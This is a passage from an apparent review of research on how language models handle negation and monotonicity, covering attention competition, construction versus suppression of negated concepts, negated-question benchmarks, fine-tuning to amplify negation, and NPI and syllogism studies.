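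Most of the contradictions were easy to find, so Schlegel and colleagues also tested models on harder ones. Models trained on the ordinary mix did 25 points worse, on average, on contradictions that needed a proof of at least 42 lines than on those that needed 12 or fewer. Models trained on contradictions with long proofs did better on long proofs than on short ones. In the fragment with "who is a dentist", they recognised 99% of the contradictions with the longest proofs but 33% of those with short ones.

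These networks failed on whichever kind of proof was missing from their training data, whereas a network too weak for the task would fail on the long proofs first. Schlegel and colleagues compare them to a bad student of logic who appears to "learn the proofs" instead of the principles. RoBERTa showed the same pattern with chains of "every" sentences. After training on contradictions built from two to six links, it scored 96% on problems with up to ten links, but only 54% on randomly generated problems in the same fragment of English.

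## Explanation from competition inside the model

A model may fail on negation even though it can process "not", because other parts of the network outweigh the result. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and feed-forward networks. The model turns that sum into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. If some heads raise the score of the right answer and others raise the score of a wrong answer by more, the wrong answer gets the higher probability.

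### Sensitive to "not" but still wrong

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Language Models Process Negation* with pairs of unfinished sentences. For example, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should end with "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should end with "dog". They gave 162 questions like this, each in four wordings, to six open base models (not yet trained as assistants) with about 7 billion parameters.

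They scored each model in two ways:

- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one.
- Sensitivity to negation is the share of pairs in which changing "indeed" to "not" raises the score of "dog" relative to "frog", whichever of them ends up ahead.

Suppose "frog" scores 5 points more than "dog" after "indeed" and 1 point more after "not". A gap of d points makes the higher-scoring word e^d times as likely as the other, so "frog" goes from about 148 times as likely as "dog" to about 2.7 times. "Not" has shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but "frog" is still more likely, so the model still gives the wrong answer.

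| Model | Accuracy after "indeed" | Accuracy after "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy after "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

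"Not" has a consistent effect even though accuracy is about 50%. If the answers were guesses, sensitivity would be about 50% too. The results were similar when Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers for each prompt. The effect of "not" is also much more consistent than the effect Gupta found for "few".

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, though, because any shift in the right direction counts, however small. A model that only gave "amphibian" less weight after "not" would pass, even if it could not identify which animals aren't amphibians.

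### Switching off late attention

To find out what was outweighing the negation, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers. They forced every head from a chosen layer onwards to attend only to the first token and the current one, so that it could no longer bring in information from words like "amphibian". Without this restriction, the heads in these models give 64% to 80% of their attention to those two tokens at the end of a prompt.

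Accuracy after "not" rose to 64–69% in all six models, while accuracy after "indeed" changed little. The best layer to start from was always in the second half of the network. This is good evidence that some late attention promotes words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the sentence negates it, much as word overlap misleads models on sentence pairs.

Late attention explains only part of the problem. Switching it off closed 22% to 41% of the gap between accuracy after "indeed" and accuracy after "not", and the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. These gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same questions they used to measure the gains.

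OLMo 2's developers published versions of the model from different stages of pretraining, so Zhou and colleagues could trace when the bias appeared. Accuracy after "not" fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, while the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. The bias towards associated words therefore comes from pretraining. This fits BERT's failures on fill-in-the-blank tests before it had seen any labelled sentence pairs.

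### Building "not a gas" or ruling out gases

A network could process "a substance that is not a gas" in two ways. It could raise the scores of substances in general and then lower those of gases (suppression), or it could build a representation of "not a gas" that directly raises the scores of solids and liquids (construction).

Zhou and colleagues looked for both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. By about layer 4, the vector for the negated word already encoded whether a "not" applied to it, so early attention had carried that information over from "not". Attention in the middle layers then moved this information to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In Llama, which has 32 layers, switching off attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, and switching it off around layer 17 raised it. The heads that process the negation and those that work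 against it are therefore only a few layers apart.

The researchers then converted the output of the middle layers into words. This output promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not near the ocean". They found signs of this kind of construction in more than 80% of prompts and signs of suppression, such as lower scores for "Europeans" after "not in Europe", in more than 30%. They concluded that models do both but rely more on construction.

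The gap between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. A prompt counted if a language model acting as judge found at least one relevant word among the top ten in any of nine layers, so each prompt had up to 90 chances to count. A match is also more likely by chance for "not in Asia" than for "in Asia", because "not in Asia" covers every other continent.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

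Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested newer models on a wider range of questions. They took questions from six existing benchmarks, added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and kept 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions. When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it changed its answer to the negated one or repeated it, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

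The eight models they tested repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 60.3% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 48.0%, with large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Example of a negated question | Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer | GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | What is not the capital of India? | 66.3% | 55.3% |
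| RippleEdits | The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___ | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| PhantomWiki | Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera? | 67.0% | 39.1% |
| SynthWorlds | Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne? | 34.9% | 31.6% |
| GQA | What is not the color of the clean shirt? (about a picture) | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| PTR | What is not the color of the sleep area of the bed? (about a picture) | 68.6% | 57.1% |

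These rates are hard to interpret because the questions are so odd. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a helpful listener might assume that the "not" was a slip and say "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models under test, to check whether each question was grammatical and clear, but told it to ignore whether the question was natural. Three of the researchers checked 240 of the questions by the same criteria. Nobody asked people to answer the negated questions, so we don't know how often a person would say "Madrid".

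The paper also doesn't report whether the two commercial models could reason in writing before they answered. The open models seem to have answered at once, since the analysis of their internals treats the last token of the prompt as the place where the answer forms. Written reasoning matters here because it reduced the effect of negation in Elkins and Chun's moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes on the formal rules of Bao and colleagues, which required following several negations in a row. It can clearly process "not" when the task is explicit, so its 60.3% is poor evidence that it can't process negation.

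The open models repeated an answer more often when the question was negated if they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied between models. The link fits the competition explanation, since a better-known fact should be harder to outweigh. But it also fits the charitable reading of the question, because a negated question about a better-known capital looks more like a mistake.

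Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. A model that usually answers "Paris" to negated questions about capitals is right except when the question is about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could evaluate, negation changed the answer less often when the original answer was also the model's most common answer under negation. Some of this may be an artefact, because an answer that a model often repeats under negation becomes one of its common answers there.

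### Why the correction falls short

Yoon and colleagues then examined how Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, finds a replacement. They found that "not" has three effects:

1. Some heads take less notice of the word that identifies the answer, such as "Spain".
2. Other heads take more notice of the words that say what kind of answer to give, such as "the capital of".
3. Some neurons in the feed-forward networks raise the score of a favourite answer of that kind, such as "Paris".

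The model's favourite answer depends very little on which answer the question rules out. In construction, by contrast, the model derives the replacement from the meaning of "not a gas".

The same effects were weaker when the model failed. On average, one head cut the share of its attention on words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, and from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. The researchers then strengthened the effects on 606 questions where the model had repeated itself. Blocking what five heads brought in from words like "Spain" left 95% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the change that "not" had caused in 256 neurons cut repetition to 59% of the questions, and doing both cut it to 58%. Random changes of the same size left nearly all the answers unchanged.

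The explanation for the effect of confidence is less certain. If confident answers are harder to override because the heads retrieve them more strongly, those heads should support the original answer more when the model fails. They didn't in any of the four models tested.

Both papers therefore find that "not" shifts the answer in the right direction, but often by too little. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to separate attention in later layers, which promotes the associated word after the network has processed the negation, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the correction, which can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude.

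Some of the disagreement may come from the studies' different questions. "Not a gas" has natural alternatives that a network can derive from the phrase's meaning, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city as a possible answer, so a stock answer is reasonable. One study also used base models, while the other used models trained as assistants. Switching off late attention on the questions about capitals would help decide between the two accounts.

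In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of negation in the smallest GPT-2 model mainly to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling those heads weakened the model's response to negation on sentences built from templates, but slightly strengthened it on 360 sentence pairs from another source, so findings from one kind of sentence may not hold for others.

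### Amplifying the model's own response

If the correction points the right way but is too weak, making it stronger should help. Yoon and colleagues tried this by training Gemma 3 12B to produce amplified word scores. For each negated question, they multiplied the change that "not" made to the model's scores until another word beat the original answer by a margin, which was larger when the model had been more confident.

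After training on questions from PopQA, the model changed its answer on 96.6% of new PopQA questions, up from 58.1%, and on 85.0% of questions from the other five benchmarks, up from 46.9%. At least 97% of the changed answers were of the right kind, such as a city when the question asked for a capital. Accuracy on the original questions stayed the same, and the average on four general tests fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. Amplifying a random response would have produced nonsense, so these results are good evidence that the model's existing response to "not" contains useful information.

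Ordinary fine-tuning on substitute answers changed the model's answers about as often, but the model learned to give stock replies. For a given kind of negated PopQA question, its most common answer made up about 92% of its replies, up from 9% before training. As with the added training pairs for sentence inference, the model learned a shortcut that satisfied the training data.

### What networks store about monotonicity

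Because "any" generally needs a downward position, it can be used to check whether a network keeps track of upward and downward positions. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) ran this check on recurrent networks (LSTMs) trained on English Wikipedia. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from each network's internal vector just before words like "any", whether the position was upward or downward. For example, one pair of sentences differed only in beginning with "No teacher" or "Some teacher". The classifier was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

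A classifier could get that score by learning a list of negative words. So the researchers trained it on eight kinds of sentence and tested it on a ninth, holding out each kind in turn. For example, they tested it on sentences with "rarely" after training it on sentences with words such as "no", "not" and "only". Accuracy was above 90% for five of the nine kinds and lowest, at 66%, for superlatives. They also trained new networks on text from which they had removed every sentence with a word like "any", and a classifier still scored 95%. The networks had therefore learned something more general about direction than a prediction that "any" might come next.

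Bylinina and Tikhonov found similar behaviour in transformers. They took 3,844 natural sentences with a negation and "any", removed the negation, and compared how well "any" fitted each version. In both BERT and GPT-2, "any" fitted the negated version better about 97% of the time. The models also treated monotonicity direction as a matter of degree, as people do. People recognise "no" as downward monotone more often than "at most", and "any" fitted better after "no" in both models.

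Yet BERT hardly uses this information when it predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built MoNLI, a set of 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in one noun. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but if "not" is removed from both, the second sentence entails the first. After training on SNLI, BERT correctly labeled 94.4% of the pairs without negation and 2.2% of the pairs with it. Adding MultiNLI to the training data, which has about 18,000 pairs with negation in both sentences, made almost no difference.

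BERT then trained on some of the negated pairs, and the researchers tested it on others with different nouns. It scored 90.0%, and its accuracy on SNLI barely changed. To find out how it did this, Geiger and colleagues compared it with a short procedure:

1. Work out which of the two nouns is more general.
2. If the sentence contains "not", reverse that relation.
3. Give the result as the answer.

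If BERT followed this procedure, some internal vector would hold the result of step 1, and changing that vector would change the answer in a predictable way. Classifiers provided evidence of such a vector. When the researchers altered BERT's internal vectors, its answers changed as expected on large subsets of MoNLI, though not on all of it. Their claim that BERT "partially" learned the theory is therefore fair.

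This is weaker support for competition than the results on "not" and "frog". It shows that BERT has information about direction that it doesn't use in inference, but not that something else outweighs that information. Geiger and colleagues reported only whether BERT's answers were right, so their results don't show whether adding "not" moved its probabilities. The SNLI training may never have taught BERT to connect direction to the label.

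### Competing terms in a syllogism

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found that attention heads in GPT-2 Medium compete when the model completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They compared the score of the right answer, "C", with that of "B". Early heads raise the score of "B" by copying the pattern of the opening sentence, "All A are B". Other heads detect that "B" has appeared twice, and a head in layer 11 then lowers its score. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt.

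Here the network corrects an early mistake, whereas in the negation study late attention spoils a correct result. The heads that make the correction were enough on their own to reproduce the model's performance on syllogisms with letters, but not on syllogisms with real words and false premises, such as "All people are blond". Heads that carry knowledge of the world therefore seem to interfere. Changing the subject (the "A" term), which should make no difference, had almost no effect with letters but a large effect with real words.

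The network's method doesn't amount to understanding "all". The term shared by both premises never appears in the conclusion of a valid syllogism, so a model that always avoided it would get every valid form right, whatever the quantifiers. GPT-2 Medium didn't avoid it consistently. It scored between 67% and 84% on four forms with only "all" and "some", and below 60% on all ten forms that contain "no" or "some are not". On one of those ten it scored 4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it nearly always preferred the shared term.

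### From one negation to two

None of these experiments tested sentences in which two negations cancel. Zhou and colleagues also studied only separate words such as "not" and left out negative prefixes like the one in "unhappy". Their findings therefore apply at most to the "not" in "not impossible", which also contains a negative prefix.

The distinction between suppression and construction matters more with two negations. For example, "An animal that is not a non-amphibian is a" should end with "frog". If each negation just lowers the scores of amphibians, two negations will lower the score of "frog" twice, and the model will answer "dog". If the network builds a representation of "non-amphibian" and applies "not" to it, the model can answer "frog". But a model that ignores both negations will also answer "frog", as DeBERTa's results on ScoNe showed, so a test of double negation needs matching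 items with a single negation.

To apply "not" to "non-amphibian", a network must also work out what each negation covers. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, store this skill in a compact form. They gave each model solved examples of a task, extracted a vector that summarised the task, and added it while the model processed a new item without examples. When the task was to find the negation word, the vector restored 80% to 90% of the performance the models had with examples, compared with 0% to 50% when the task was to find the negation's scope. The scope task requires longer answers, which may explain part of the difference.

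The procedure that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT would also fail on sentences with two negations, because step 2 checks only whether the sentence contains "not". Given a second "not", it still reverses the relation only once and gives the wrong answer. DeBERTa made this mistake after training on MoNLI, and stopped making it after training on examples with two negations.
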